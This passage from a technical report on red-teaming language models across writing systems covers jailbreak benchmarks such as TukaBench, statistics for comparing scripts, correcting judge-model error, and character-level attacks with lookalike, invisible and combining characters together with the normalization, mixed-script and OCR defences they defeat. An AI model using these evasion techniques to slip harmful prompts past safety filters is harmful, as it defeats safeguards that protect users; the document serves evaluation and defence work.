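| Kazakh | 82.7% | 78.0% | – | 1.8 billion Cyrillic, no Latin |
| Uzbek | 67.9% | 68.6% | – | 492 million Cyrillic, 617 million Latin |
| Uyghur | – | 64.5% | 70.8% | Not included |

Scores are 14 points higher in Latin script for Crimean Tatar but 5 points lower for Kazakh, so Latin letters in themselves can't explain the difference. Scores mostly follow the amount of text in each script. Uyghur fits this pattern too, because nearly all Uyghur text is in Arabic script. Llama 3.1 70B is one exception, scoring 41.3% on Uyghur in Latin script and only 28.5% in Arabic script.

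These scores are for clean questions, but an attack study could use the same languages. If attacks lower scores more in Cyrillic than in Latin for both Crimean Tatar and Kazakh, the script is a likely cause. If they lower scores more in Cyrillic for Crimean Tatar but more in Latin for Kazakh, the amount of text in each script is a better explanation.

Simplified and Traditional Chinese are a weaker pair. They share many characters and work the same way, so comparing them can show whether a model's familiarity with particular characters matters, but not whether Chinese writing is more vulnerable to attack than alphabetic writing. Results conflict even without an attack. In *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (2025), most models scored higher on Traditional questions than on Simplified versions produced by GPT-4o. Earlier results from the TMMLU+ benchmark suggested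 that models not built for Traditional Chinese did better on Simplified.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that GPT-4o changed some of the wording. A dedicated converter such as OpenCC, which Shim and colleagues used, reduces that risk. Starting from Traditional text also helps, because one Simplified character can correspond to several Traditional ones. For example, 发 can be 發 ("send out") or 髮 ("hair").

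### Counting scripts rather than languages

Most languages have only one script in regular use, so a broad study also has to compare different languages. It needs several languages per script to separate the effect of the script from that of the language.

Amharic is the only one of TukaBench's seven African languages that doesn't use Latin script. Models gave off-target answers to Amharic prompts much more often than to Hausa ones, although Akinode and colleagues put the two languages at a similar resource level. They suggest that the main cause is the Ethiopic script, which tokenizers split inefficiently. This is plausible, but one language isn't enough to show it. Adding Tigrinya, which uses the same script, would be a good start.

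The test content should also match across languages. Isbarov and colleagues warn against comparing their languages directly, because the Kazakh mathematics questions are at middle-school level while the Uzbek and Turkish questions imitate university entrance exams. Shim and colleagues used FLEURS, which has parallel speech and text in more than 100 languages. Parallel sentences bring back the problems of translation, so native speakers still need to check them.

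Suppose a study covers fifteen languages, eleven in Latin script and one each in Arabic, Devanagari, Hangul and Thai. The eleven Latin-script languages share most of their letters, lookalikes and many tokens, so their results are not independent. If a developer has trained a filter to catch Latin lookalikes, the model may do well on all eleven for that one reason.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of how much the extra languages add. If the results for *n* languages in a script have an average correlation of *r* with one another, their value is roughly that of this many independent results:

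*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

With eleven languages and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 11 ÷ 6, or about 1.8. Even a correlation of 0.2 gives only about 3.7. The tester doesn't know the true correlation in advance, but zero would be a very optimistic guess.

Adding more Latin-script languages also can't make up for having too few other scripts. If script made no difference, each of the five scripts would be about equally likely to rank safest, so Latin would rank first by chance about one time in five. A test based only on ranking would need twenty scripts to bring that chance down to the usual 5% threshold. An analysis that uses the size of the differences might need fewer, but it would have to make an assumption about how much scripts normally vary.

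The error bars should reflect how prompts are grouped within languages and languages within scripts. One common method, the bootstrap, resamples the data thousands of times to measure how much the result varies. If the claim is about scripts, each draw should select whole scripts first, then languages within them, then prompts. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* applies the same principle to features, keeping each feature's observations together in each of 10,000 draws. With only five scripts, even this method is unreliable, and it is better to report the five results and avoid general claims about writing systems.

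### Clean scores and floors

The task success rate already leaves out items that the model gets wrong in clean form. The relative drop (the loss in score divided by the clean score) needs more care because scores have a floor.

Nearly all of TUMLU's questions have four options, so a model that guesses will score about 25%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.4% in Azerbaijani and 29.9% in Uzbek. Suppose an attack makes every question unreadable, so the model has to guess. Its score would fall by 23.4 points in Azerbaijani, a relative drop of 48%, but by only 4.9 points in Uzbek, a relative drop of 16%. Judged by relative drop, the model would look three times as robust in Uzbek, even though the attack succeeded completely in both languages.

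The tester can correct for this by dividing by the distance to the floor:

*share of ability lost = (clean score − attacked score) ÷ (clean score − chance score)*

Both languages now lose 100%, but Uzbek started less than five points above chance, so a few lucky guesses could change its result completely. It would be more sensible to set a minimum starting accuracy in advance, such as 15 points above chance, and report no robustness figure for cells below it.

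The real floor can also be lower than chance. When the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B scored 17.3% in Uzbek. Isbarov and colleagues attribute such drops to answers in the wrong format, which their scoring program couldn't match. A tester can measure the floor by testing the model on questions scrambled beyond recognition.

Similarly, an attack can only overturn a refusal if the model refuses the unmodified prompt. In a sample of 50 harmful TukaBench prompts, native speakers found that GPT-4o refused 24 in Swahili, four in Yoruba and two in Igbo, so the rate at which an attack overturns refusals in Igbo would be based on only two prompts.

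### How many prompts

Here a cell means one combination of script, kind of edit and model. To tell two success rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, apart, each cell needs about this many prompts:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it's real. For rates of 30% and 40%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 353 prompts per cell. Telling 30% from 50% takes about 90 prompts per cell, and telling 30% from 35% takes nearly 1,400.

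Only prompts whose outcome the attack could change count towards the total. If a model refuses half the harmful prompts in clean form, the tester needs about 700 prompts to get 353 refusals. TukaBench's largest set has 343 prompts per language, close to the number needed to detect a ten-point difference. With its sets of 100, a tester could reliably detect only a difference of about 19 points or more, such as 30% against 49%.

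Parallel prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because the tester can compare the two versions of each prompt directly. Suppose the attack works only in the first script on 5% of prompts, only in the second on 15%, and in both on 25%. The rates are again 30% and 40%, but about 155 pairs are enough. This reduction depends on the two versions usually having the same outcome.

Making many comparisons further increases the sample size needed. Ten scripts form 45 pairs, so a 5% threshold would produce about two false differences even if all ten were equally exposed. The tester can choose a few comparisons in advance or use a stricter threshold. The simplest correction for testing all 45 pairs is to divide the threshold by 45, which raises the required sample size from 353 to about 760.

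### Three labels instead of two

An edited prompt can make a model comply, refuse or misunderstand. Misunderstanding is easy to mislabel, and TukaBench shows how much it can matter.

The benchmark covers Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba, with English for comparison. Each language has 100 harmful prompts translated from the English benchmark JailbreakBench, 100 similar-looking harmless prompts, and 100 harmful prompts adapted to African settings. People in Nigeria wrote another 343 harmful prompts in English for translators to localize. Every language except Xhosa also has versions of those 343 prompts that mix the language with English.

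Akinode and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to give each answer one of three labels. "Jailbroken" means the answer substantially complies with the harmful prompt, "refused" means it explicitly refuses, and "deflected" means it does neither. Deflected answers are often off-target because the model didn't understand the prompt. The table gives the average over sixteen models for harmful prompts with no character edits and no English mixed in.

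| Language of prompt | Jailbroken | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.8% | 78.1% | 6.1% |
| Six African languages (without Xhosa) | 17.2% | 62.7% | 20.1% |

A tester with only two labels, safe and failed, would have to count deflected answers as one or the other. If they count as safe, the safe rate is 84.2% in English and 82.8% in the African languages, a gap of only 1.4 percentage points. If they count as failures, the failure rate is 21.9% in English and 37.3% in the African languages, a gap of 15.4 points.

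The English figures may also make the gap look smaller than it is. Before translation, the team used GPT-5.2 to remove newly written prompts that it trivially refused. This step selected for prompts that get past at least one model in English, and the team made no matching selection in the other languages.

Native speakers' labels show the problem more sharply. These are for 50 harmful prompts on each of five models.

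| Language | Jailbroken | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% |
| Hausa | 47.6% | 42.8% | 9.6% |
| Amharic | 21.6% | 15.2% | 63.2% |

Amharic looks like the safest of the three on attack success alone, although the models refused only about one Amharic prompt in seven. Most of their other answers missed the point, and that protection may not last. On the 343 new Amharic prompts, deflections fell from 50.2% with Grok 3 to 27.4% with Grok 4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%.

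The deflected label is still too broad to measure misunderstanding, because the judge's instructions also count incomplete and evasive answers as deflected. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English prompts, and it surely understood most of them. Harmless prompts make misunderstanding easier to measure because they give a model less reason to be evasive. GPT-4o deflected 13% of the harmless prompts in English and 39% in Amharic, which points to a problem with comprehension.

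The results on harmless prompts also need checking. The judge labeled 72% of GPT-5.2's responses to harmless English prompts as refusals, which is surprisingly high even for prompts that resemble harmful ones. The judge's instructions printed in the paper describe the user's prompt as a harmful request, which may have influenced its labels if the team used the same wording for the harmless set.

For a character-level test, the best control is to apply the same edits to harmless questions with known answers. If the model answers these correctly at a given edit strength, it can probably read harmful prompts edited in the same way. A low jailbreak rate is weak evidence that the model is safe if it can't answer the harmless questions.

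### Who labels the answers

Native speakers are the best available standard, though an imperfect one. For TukaBench, three people labelled each of 1,500 answers, and the majority label became the reference. All three chose different labels for 85 answers, 36 of them in Amharic. At $0.20 per label, three labels cost $0.60 per answer. With ten scripts, five kinds of edit and 353 prompts for each combination of script and edit, each model produces 17,650 answers, which cost about $10,600 to label.

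A judge model is much cheaper than native speakers but less reliable. GPT-4.1 matched the native speakers' majority on 79.8% of Swahili answers and 57.0% of Amharic ones. Both rates were lower than the judge's in the ten-language government exercise, which had a simpler choice of labels. Newer judges did only a little better. Overall agreement was 65.1% for GPT-4.1, 69.5% for Gemini 3.5 and 68.2% for Claude Opus 5, and neither newer model got above 63% in Amharic. All these figures probably overstate the judges' reliability because they exclude answers on which the three native speakers disagreed completely.

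GPT-4.1, the judge, may also have missed many harmful answers. Native speakers labelled 25.7% of GPT-5.2's answers in their sample as jailbroken, while GPT-4.1 labelled 9.3% as jailbroken on the full set of prompts in the same six languages. The two sets of prompts differed, so the gap doesn't directly measure the judge's error, but it is large enough to be worrying.

In back-translation, a program translates the answer into English for an English-speaking reviewer or judge. This is cheap and useful for a first look, but a translation can turn a garbled answer into a fluent one, or lose the detail that made it harmful. Akinode and colleagues used back-translation to check their localized prompts, but didn't rely on it to label answers. They avoided Google Translate for Yoruba because it doesn't reliably preserve the language's accents and other marks, and avoided commercial language models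 because they often refused to translate harmful prompts.

Models sometimes answer in an unexpected language. When Isbarov and colleagues asked questions in Crimean Tatar, almost all the answers mixed Crimean Tatar with Turkish. A back-translation system set to the wrong language could easily mistranslate them.

For most budgets, it makes sense to have a judge label everything and native speakers label a random sample in every script. The team can use back-translation to help find odd cases, but shouldn't use it to decide their labels.

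### Correcting for judge error

The human labels also let the tester correct the success rate that the judge reports.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly labels as failed. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation, which starts from the two ways an answer can end up with a "success" label:

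*observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)*

Solving for the true rate gives:

*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose the judge reports a 20% success rate in each of two scripts. In the first, its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95, so the true rate is 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 17.6%. In the second, its sensitivity is 0.60 and its specificity is 0.98, so the true rate is 0.18 ÷ 0.58, or 31%. The table breaks down the reported 20% for each script.

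| Per 1,000 answers | First script | Second script |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 176 | 310 |
| Real successes the judge catches | 159 | 186 |
| Failed attacks it labels as successes | 41 | 14 |
| Successes it reports | 200 | 200 |

A sensitivity of 0.60 isn't far-fetched. In the Japanese part of the government exercise, the judge caught about half of one model's unacceptable answers.

The correction adds uncertainty because sensitivity and specificity are estimates. Suppose each script has 353 answers labelled by the judge, plus 200 labelled by people, 50 of which are real successes. Without the correction, the 20% has a margin of error of about 4 points. With the correction, a simple version of the formula from Lee and colleagues gives 17.6% plus or minus 6 points for the first script and 31% plus or minus 11 points for the second. The 353 prompts from the earlier calculation are therefore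 a minimum, and a weak judge can make many more necessary.

More human labels help, but the mix of successes and failures matters too. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten real successes and ten real failures, then collecting more of whichever type adds most to the uncertainty. The labelled sample doesn't need the same success rate as the full test, as long as the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both.

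That condition is a good reason not to reuse English figures for another script. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that one set of human labels can serve several models only if the judge behaves the same way with all of them. The same caution applies to sharing labels across scripts, or between clean and edited text. The correction also becomes unstable as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1, where the judge is no better than chance and the formula divides by zero.

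A reported attack success rate of zero can be equally uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, found that one judge detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a judge reports no successful attacks in Amharic, there may have been none or the judge may be unable to recognize them, and only human labels can show which.

When the judge uses three labels, the tester can correct the share of responses labelled "jailbroken" against everything else, then do the same for "refused", using separate sensitivity and specificity figures for each. Subtracting both corrected shares from 100% gives the estimate for "deflected". Overall agreement, such as 57% in Amharic, isn't enough for this correction because it doesn't show which labels the judge confuses.

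Repeated attempts make false alarms more common. Akinode and colleagues also tried an attack that adds random characters to a prompt and stops once the judge reports a success. On the 343 new prompts, GPT-5.2's average jailbreak rate across the eight languages rose from 12.2% to 30.0%. Some of that rise could be because the judge had more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly reports success on 5% of failed attempts, and its mistakes are independent, seven failed attempts will produce at least one false alarm about 30% of the time. Testers should therefore allow the same number of attempts in every script and have people check the answers that ended the search.

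## Lookalike and invisible characters in each script

English gives an attacker plenty of lookalike characters to swap in, but Khmer has very few. The usual defences remove a different share of these lookalikes in each script, and some damage ordinary text in languages that an English test would never include.

### Experiments on English in 2021

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) showed that edits a reader can't see could break working language systems. The attacks used four kinds of edit: lookalike characters, invisible characters, control characters that display text in a different order from the one stored, and control characters that hide letters on screen but leave them in the stored text. A search program with access to the model's output, but not its inner workings, tried many placements of up to five edits per text and kept the most damaging ones.

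Facebook's English-French system translated "And I think about my father" perfectly. When one invisible character was inserted after the *a* of *about*, the system apparently treated the rest of the word as the French *bout* ("end") and produced a sentence about the end of a race. The BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference, fell from 100 to 19.3. With five invisible characters, most of the output was the word *et* ("and") repeated dozens of times.

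Results on classifiers varied more. Lookalikes, reordering and deletions cut the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%, but invisible characters had no effect on it, on a model that finds names in text, or on one that labels emotions. Boucher and colleagues suspect that these models' tokenizers discarded the invisible characters, or that the training text had contained them. The effect of an invisible character therefore depends on the system as well as the character.

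Some of the success rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. In one test, the attacker tried to make a model pick a chosen label out of three, and up to 80% of attempts succeeded. But the attacker targeted each label in turn, including the correct one, so about a third of attempts would have succeeded without any edit.

Every text in these experiments was in English, and only the translations were in another language. *Bad Characters* describes a plausible threat in which a government uses such edits to hide incitement in a language that a platform's moderators can't read, but none of the experiments tested it. *Fall of Giants*, also from 2021, raised the same problem and identified 24 zero-width characters that could disturb text-processing services. The systems in both papers are old now, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest.

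### Counting substitutes in 24 scripts

The fullest count of these characters in other scripts comes from research on watermarking, which hides a signal in a text so that someone with the right key can later identify the text's source. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies watermarks that swap in lookalikes and insert invisible characters, the same kinds of characters an attacker would use.

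They used 1,012 sentences translated into 40 language varieties, so the content was the same in each. The varieties use 24 scripts, if Simplified and Traditional Chinese count separately. For each variety, they calculated capacity, the average number of hidden bits that one character of ordinary text can carry. The part that comes from lookalikes is:

*lookalike capacity = the sum, over all characters, of frequency × log₂(number of forms)*

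The number of forms includes the character itself, so a character with no substitute has one form and carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A character with eight forms can carry three bits, because choosing one of eight takes three yes-or-no decisions.

Suppose a language has two equally frequent letters, one with eight forms and the other with one. Choosing among eight forms encodes 3 bits, and a single form encodes none, so the capacity is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0, or 1.5 bits per character. If the first letter made up 80% of the text, the capacity would rise to 2.4 bits per character, even though the alphabet and its lookalikes stayed the same.

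English has 4.78 bits of lookalike capacity if each character counts by how often it appears in running text, but only 2.09 if every letter of the alphabet counts equally. The difference is large because the space and the common vowels have many substitutes.

Each gap between two characters can hold nothing or one of four invisible characters, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per gap. In Arabic script and many South and Southeast Asian scripts, two of the four change how neighbouring letters connect, so a reader might notice them. Leaving those two out reduces the figure to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

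| Language | Script | Lookalikes | Invisible characters | Total bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 4.78 | 2.30 | 7.09 |
| Swahili | Latin | 4.79 | 2.30 | 7.09 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 3.79 | 2.31 | 6.10 |
| Persian | Arabic | 4.06 | 1.57 | 5.63 |
| Korean | Hangul | 1.38 | 2.29 | 3.67 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 1.07 | 2.29 | 3.37 |
| Mandarin | Simplified Chinese | 0.90 | 2.27 | 3.16 |
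| Thai | Thai | 0.76 | 2.30 | 3.07 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 1.47 | 1.57 | 3.05 |
| Khmer | Khmer | 0.57 | 1.57 | 2.14 |

(Some totals differ from the sum by 0.01 because of rounding.)

English and Swahili have the highest totals and Khmer the lowest. The average is 6.81 bits for the eleven Latin-script languages, 3.21 for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and 2.93 for nine South Asian languages in Brahmic scripts, the family that includes Devanagari, Bengali and Tamil.

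Most of the difference comes from compatibility variants, extra code points that Unicode treats as versions of an ordinary character. Latin letters have full-width forms for East Asian typesetting and bold, italic and other styled forms for mathematics. Arabic letters have separate code points for the shapes they take at the start, middle and end of a word. Unicode includes many of these forms for compatibility with older character sets. Brahmic letters have hardly any. The variants add more than three bits per character in most Latin-script languages and almost nothing in Brahmic scripts.

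Chinese, Japanese and Korean have almost no lookalikes for their own characters. Other characters, such as digits, punctuation and Latin letters, account for all of Korean's lookalike capacity and 49% to 65% of the capacity in Chinese and Japanese. A lookalike edit to a Korean test item may therefore change a digit and leave the Hangul as it was.

### Script and resource level

Script accounts for 96% of the variation in total capacity. When Nemecek and colleagues shuffled the languages among the scripts 10,000 times, the figure was never that high. For example, Arabic, Persian and Urdu, which all use Arabic script, belong to three different resource classes, but their capacities are within 0.29 bits of one another.

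Within Latin script, resource level had no detectable effect on capacity. The correlation between the two was only 0.095 (*p* = 0.78), though eleven languages are too few to rule out a modest effect. Swahili (class 2 on a resource scale from 0 to 5) has the same capacity as English (class 5). Vietnamese (class 4) and Yoruba (class 2) have about one bit less than most of the others because they use many accented letters with few substitutes.

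Across scripts, capacity rises with resource level (correlation 0.54, 95% interval 0.14 to 0.83, counting each script as one observation). Languages with little training text tend to use scripts with few lookalikes. Twenty of the 24 scripts have only one language in the sample, so the data can't separate the effect of script from the effect of resource level.

### How far supply predicts success

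A letter with sixteen forms has four times the watermark capacity of a letter with two, because a watermark can use every form to carry information. But an attacker needs only one substitute that fools both the reader and the model. A more useful figure for a red team would be the share of characters in ordinary text that have at least one convincing substitute. English would probably still lead on that measure, but perhaps by less.

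Many of the counted forms aren't convincing lookalikes. Nemecek and colleagues drew the characters in fonts a typical reader might have and measured how much each substitute differed from the original, with 0 meaning identical. English substitutes differed by 0.62 on average, because many are in a different style or width. When only the closest substitute for each character was used, the average fell to 0.14.

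Near-identical characters are also much rarer in some scripts. Among lookalikes from other scripts, they account for 13.2% of the capacity in English, 2.8% in Russian and 0.2% in Bengali and Arabic. Many of Bengali's listed lookalikes come from Tirhuta, a related script that common fonts don't include, so a reader would see an empty box instead. All these measurements are computational, and nobody asked people what they noticed.

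The count may also miss lookalikes, because those from other scripts come from a list that Unicode's contributors maintain by hand, and its coverage of Chinese characters and Indic scripts is sparse. Missing entries can't explain the whole gap between scripts, because the number of compatibility variants, which come from a systematic table, differs just as sharply. Still, a low count for Khmer or Burmese is weak evidence that an attacker who knows the script would find no lookalikes.

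A tester can look for missing lookalikes by comparing the shapes of characters. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues used an image-recognition network to sort characters into lookalike groups that were similar to Unicode's own mappings. For a script with only a short list of lookalikes, a sensible first step before testing would be to run such a program and ask native readers to check the matches.

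### Direct tests across languages

Few studies directly compare these attacks across languages. The closest is *DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested programs that try to tell AI-written text from human writing. Here an attack succeeds when the detector gives the wrong answer, which is closer to the task success rate than to overturning a refusal.

The benchmark covers five languages in Latin script (English, German, French, Spanish and Portuguese), plus Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Four of its eight attacks paraphrase the text. The other four repeat a character, delete one, replace one with a lookalike or insert a zero-width character. Each character attack edits 15% of the words.

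The average score across four detectors ranged from 41.1% in Russian to 46.8% in Chinese, with higher scores meaning better detection. The gap is small and is weak evidence about lookalikes, because the averages combine all eight attacks. Russian also had the lowest score on unedited text, so the attacks may not have reduced detection more there than in other languages. Scores varied more from one attack to another in Chinese and Arabic than in the European languages, so the average is an especially poor guide to the effect of any one attack in those two.

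The choice of detector mattered far more than the language. Under the four character attacks, the detector GECScore's score fell from 83.2% to 31.0%, while the score of a classifier based on the mDeBERTa language model fell from nearly 100% to 98.3%. Someone comparing scripts with just one of these detectors could easily find a large effect or almost none, depending on which they used.

The zero-width edits probably weren't equivalent in every script either. Wu and colleagues describe them as invisible to readers of any language, but their set includes the zero-width non-joiner, which can disconnect two letters within an Arabic word and visibly change their shape. For this reason, Nemecek and colleagues left it out of their count for Arabic script.

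A fairer test would report results for lookalikes and invisible characters separately in each language. No one has run such a test yet, so which substitute characters exist is better documented than how well attacks using them work.

### Normalization by script

Defences are better documented than attacks. The table shows how much lookalike capacity remains in eight languages after each of three defences that Nemecek and colleagues tested.

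| Language | Compatibility normalization (NFKC) | Mixed-script detection | Mapping lookalikes to one form |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59% | 94% | 47% |
| Russian | 77% | 84% | 42% |
| Persian | 51% | 97% | 15% |
| Mandarin (Simplified) | 49% | 97% | 46% |
| Korean | 72% | 96% | 59% |
| Hindi | 82% | 66% | 42% |
| Thai | 90% | 64% | 18% |
| Khmer | 78% | 73% | 35% |

These percentages are shares of capacity, so they don't directly measure how often attacks succeed. A defence that reduces a letter from eight forms to two removes two-thirds of its capacity but still leaves the attacker a substitute.

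NFKC removed 96% of the pairs that involve a compatibility variant but kept 93% of the pairs that mix scripts, such as Latin *a* and Cyrillic *а*. It therefore helps most in scripts with many compatibility variants. A developer who tests it on English would see it remove about two-fifths of the lookalike capacity, but it removes only 9% in Tamil.

Normalization also depends on the software version. The library in the study used data from Unicode 14, so it couldn't merge variants added later. Of the 8,275 code points in the substitution sets, 158 were too new for it, including some that can replace common Cyrillic letters.

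NFKC also changes ordinary text in several scripts. The Thai word for water, น้ำ, ends in a vowel sign that NFKC splits into two code points. The word may look the same on screen but reach the model as different tokens. In Arabic, NFKC expands ﷺ, a single character for the blessing that follows the Prophet Muhammad's name, into a four-word phrase of eighteen characters with the same meaning.

### Mixed-script detection

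A mixed-script detector flags words that combine scripts that don't normally occur together. The version in the table allows Latin letters alongside Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, because ordinary text in those languages often contains both.

In English, the check flagged 94.7% of words when the watermark replaced every character it could, and no words in the unedited text. It flagged only 0.5% when the watermark avoided mixing scripts within a word. Many of the characters it misses are compatibility variants, which NFKC converts to their standard forms, so an English-language service gains a lot by using both the check and NFKC.

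The detector removes a larger share of the capacity in Brahmic and Southeast Asian scripts because their lookalikes mostly come from related scripts, and it looks for that kind of mixing. Sometimes it catches a lookalike almost by accident. In Tamil text, for example, the virama, the mark that removes a vowel, makes up 14.4% of characters. It has a lookalike that Unicode treats as a shared mark but doesn't list for use with Tamil, so any word containing that lookalike triggers the detector.

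Legitimate text can also trigger it. The Russian *USB-кабель* ("USB cable") mixes Latin and Cyrillic, and the English *β-carotene* mixes Greek and Latin. The problem is worse in languages without spaces between words. The detector in the study treated everything between two spaces as one unit, so an English brand name in a Thai sentence could make it flag a whole phrase.

These cases make the detector better suited to warnings than to automatic deletion. A service could split text at hyphens and proper word boundaries, then check only for letters from another script inside a word. It should also measure how often the detector flags clean text in each language it serves, because a detector that never flags clean English may still flag a Russian user's question about cables.

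### Mapping lookalikes to one form

Unicode also provides a mapping that replaces lookalike characters with a shared form, called a skeleton. This mapping removes most of the lookalike capacity in Arabic script, Greek, Thai, Armenian and Hebrew, leaving 13% to 21%. In Latin-script languages, 44% to 49% remains because the mapping doesn't merge all the compatibility variants and unusual spaces.

Skeletons are meant for comparing names, for example to check whether a new domain name imitates an existing one. They make poor input for a language model. The mapping turns *m* into *rn*, the digit 1 into a lowercase *l*, and 0 into a capital *O*, so "10 metres" becomes "lO rnetres".

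The results are worse for other scripts because many of the shared forms are Latin. The *о* and *а* in the Russian *вода* ("water") become Latin letters, and the Arabic ماء ("water") gets a Latin *l* in the middle. A defence meant to remove mixed-script words would therefore create them in ordinary Russian and Arabic text.

A safer approach is to leave the original text alone and compare its skeleton with the skeletons of blocked words. If the model needs cleaner input, the mapping should follow the language of each word, so that a Cyrillic *а* in an English word becomes Latin and a Latin *a* in a Russian word becomes Cyrillic. The service must first identify the language correctly, which is harder in short or mixed text.

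Combining the full mapping with compatibility normalization and merging unusual spaces removed the watermark in all 40 varieties, leaving the detector close to chance. So a defender can remove nearly all of the substitutes in this study, whatever the script, but it is difficult to do this without damaging the text.

### Removing invisible characters

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues wrote that invisible characters generally affect formatting rather than meaning, and recommended removing a standard set of them in many applications. That is reasonable for English, except for some emojis that use an invisible joiner to combine several pictures into one.

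Persian spelling regularly uses the zero-width non-joiner. The verb می‌خواهم ("I want") has one after its prefix, which keeps the prefix visually separate without adding a space. A filter that strips it produces میخواهم, with the two parts joined. Most Persian readers would still understand the word, but the spelling is nonstandard and a tokenizer may split it differently. The Persian sample contained 1,739 non-joiners, or nearly two per sentence.

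Joiners also affect spelling in several South Asian scripts, where they control whether consonants combine into a single shape. In Sinhala, the first word of Sri Lanka's name, ශ්‍රී, contains a zero-width joiner. Without it, the consonants don't combine and the word looks wrong.

Deciding whether to strip invisible characters is hardest in Khmer. They account for 1.57 of its 2.14 bits of capacity, so stripping them removes about 74% of the total, compared with about a third in English. But it also deletes the zero-width spaces that mark word breaks.

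Stripping the invisible characters also widens the gap between scripts. The highest total capacity is 3.3 times the lowest before stripping and 8.5 times the lowest afterwards. Nemecek and colleagues also found that, without the invisible characters, a detector needs about 2 code points to recognise the watermark in English and 93 in Lao, because so few Lao characters have a lookalike. An attacker who could use only lookalikes would have far fewer places to edit in Lao than in English.

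A better filter would use context. It could keep a non-joiner between two Arabic letters that would otherwise connect, or after a virama in an Indic script, but remove one from the middle of an English word. The rules for international domain names already allow joiners only in certain positions. In Khmer, the filter could keep single zero-width spaces and remove long runs of them. An attacker could still put an unnecessary non-joiner in a permitted position, so Persian would remain somewhat more exposed than English, but the filter would preserve its ordinary spelling. Testing such a filter requires native text, which already contained some of these invisible characters in 22 of the 40 varieties in the study.

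### Reading the text as an image

Another defence, which needs no list of characters, is to render the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR), so the model receives only what a person would see. In *Bad Characters*, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and most of those that used lookalikes. OCR mistakes on clean text also lowered the translation system's BLEU score by 6.2%. The test used English text and OCR tuned to the font. The loss could well be larger in scripts that OCR reads less accurately.

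Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, found a way around this defence by adding small accents and other combining marks to letters, which people can see but easily ignore. Five marks per text cut the accuracy of a toxicity classifier protected by image reading from 87.6% to 31.8%. For each of twelve marked sentences, between 80% and 99.5% of the 200 people surveyed correctly judged whether it was toxic.

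The attack also worked on German. A system that translates German into English directly from images lost 58% of its score, close to the 60% lost by an English-French system that reads the text from an image before translating it. Because the two systems are built differently and German and English both use Latin script, this is only weak evidence that the weakness extends beyond English.

An English-language service could filter out nearly all combining marks without losing much meaning. In Yoruba, the same filter would turn *ọkọ̀* ("vehicle") and *ọkọ* ("husband") into *oko* ("farm"). In Hindi, where vowel signs are also combining marks, it would reduce पानी ("water") to its two consonants, पन.

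## How tokenizers change the effect of one edit

The effective size of an edit depends on the share of a word's tokens it replaces. Changing one letter can replace all of a word's tokens in one script but only a twelfth of them in another.

### Byte-pair encoding, merge by merge

Suppose a tokenizer's training text consists of *water* six times, *later* four times, *her* three times, *at* twice and the Hindi पानी ("water") once. At each step, byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols within words.

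1. *e* and *r* occur together 13 times, so *er* becomes a token.
2. *a* and *t* occur together 12 times, which gives *at*.
3. *at* and *er* now occur together 10 times, which gives *ater*.
4. *w* and *ater* occur together 6 times, which gives *water*.

If the vocabulary has room for only four merges, training ends here. The Hindi word has twelve bytes, and its most frequent pair occurs only three times. That pair is never merged, so the tokenizer encodes the word as single bytes, which is called byte fallback. Real tokenizers make 100,000 merges or more, but all scripts still share a limited number, and the most frequent pairs are merged first.

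The tokenizer splits new text by applying its merges in the order it learned them. The table shows the effect of typing *y* for *t* in *water* and ण for न in the Hindi word पानी. The result, पाणी, is a misspelling in Hindi but correct in Marathi. ByT5's tokenizer makes no merges and treats every byte as a token. Tekken, Mistral's tokenizer, has about 131,000 tokens. Each two-character code, such as E0, is one byte and one token.

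| Tokenizer | Edit | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-merge example | water → wayer | water | w, a, y, er |
| ByT5 | water → wayer | w, a, t, e, r | w, a, y, e, r |
| Four-merge example and ByT5 | पानी → पाणी | E0 A4 AA E0 A4 BE E0 A4 **A8** E0 A5 80 | E0 A4 AA E0 A4 BE E0 A4 **A3** E0 A5 80 |
| Tekken | Odia ପାଣି → ପାନି ("water") | E0 AC AA E0 AC BE E0 AC **A3** E0 AC BF | E0 AC AA E0 AC BE E0 AC **A8** E0 AC BF |

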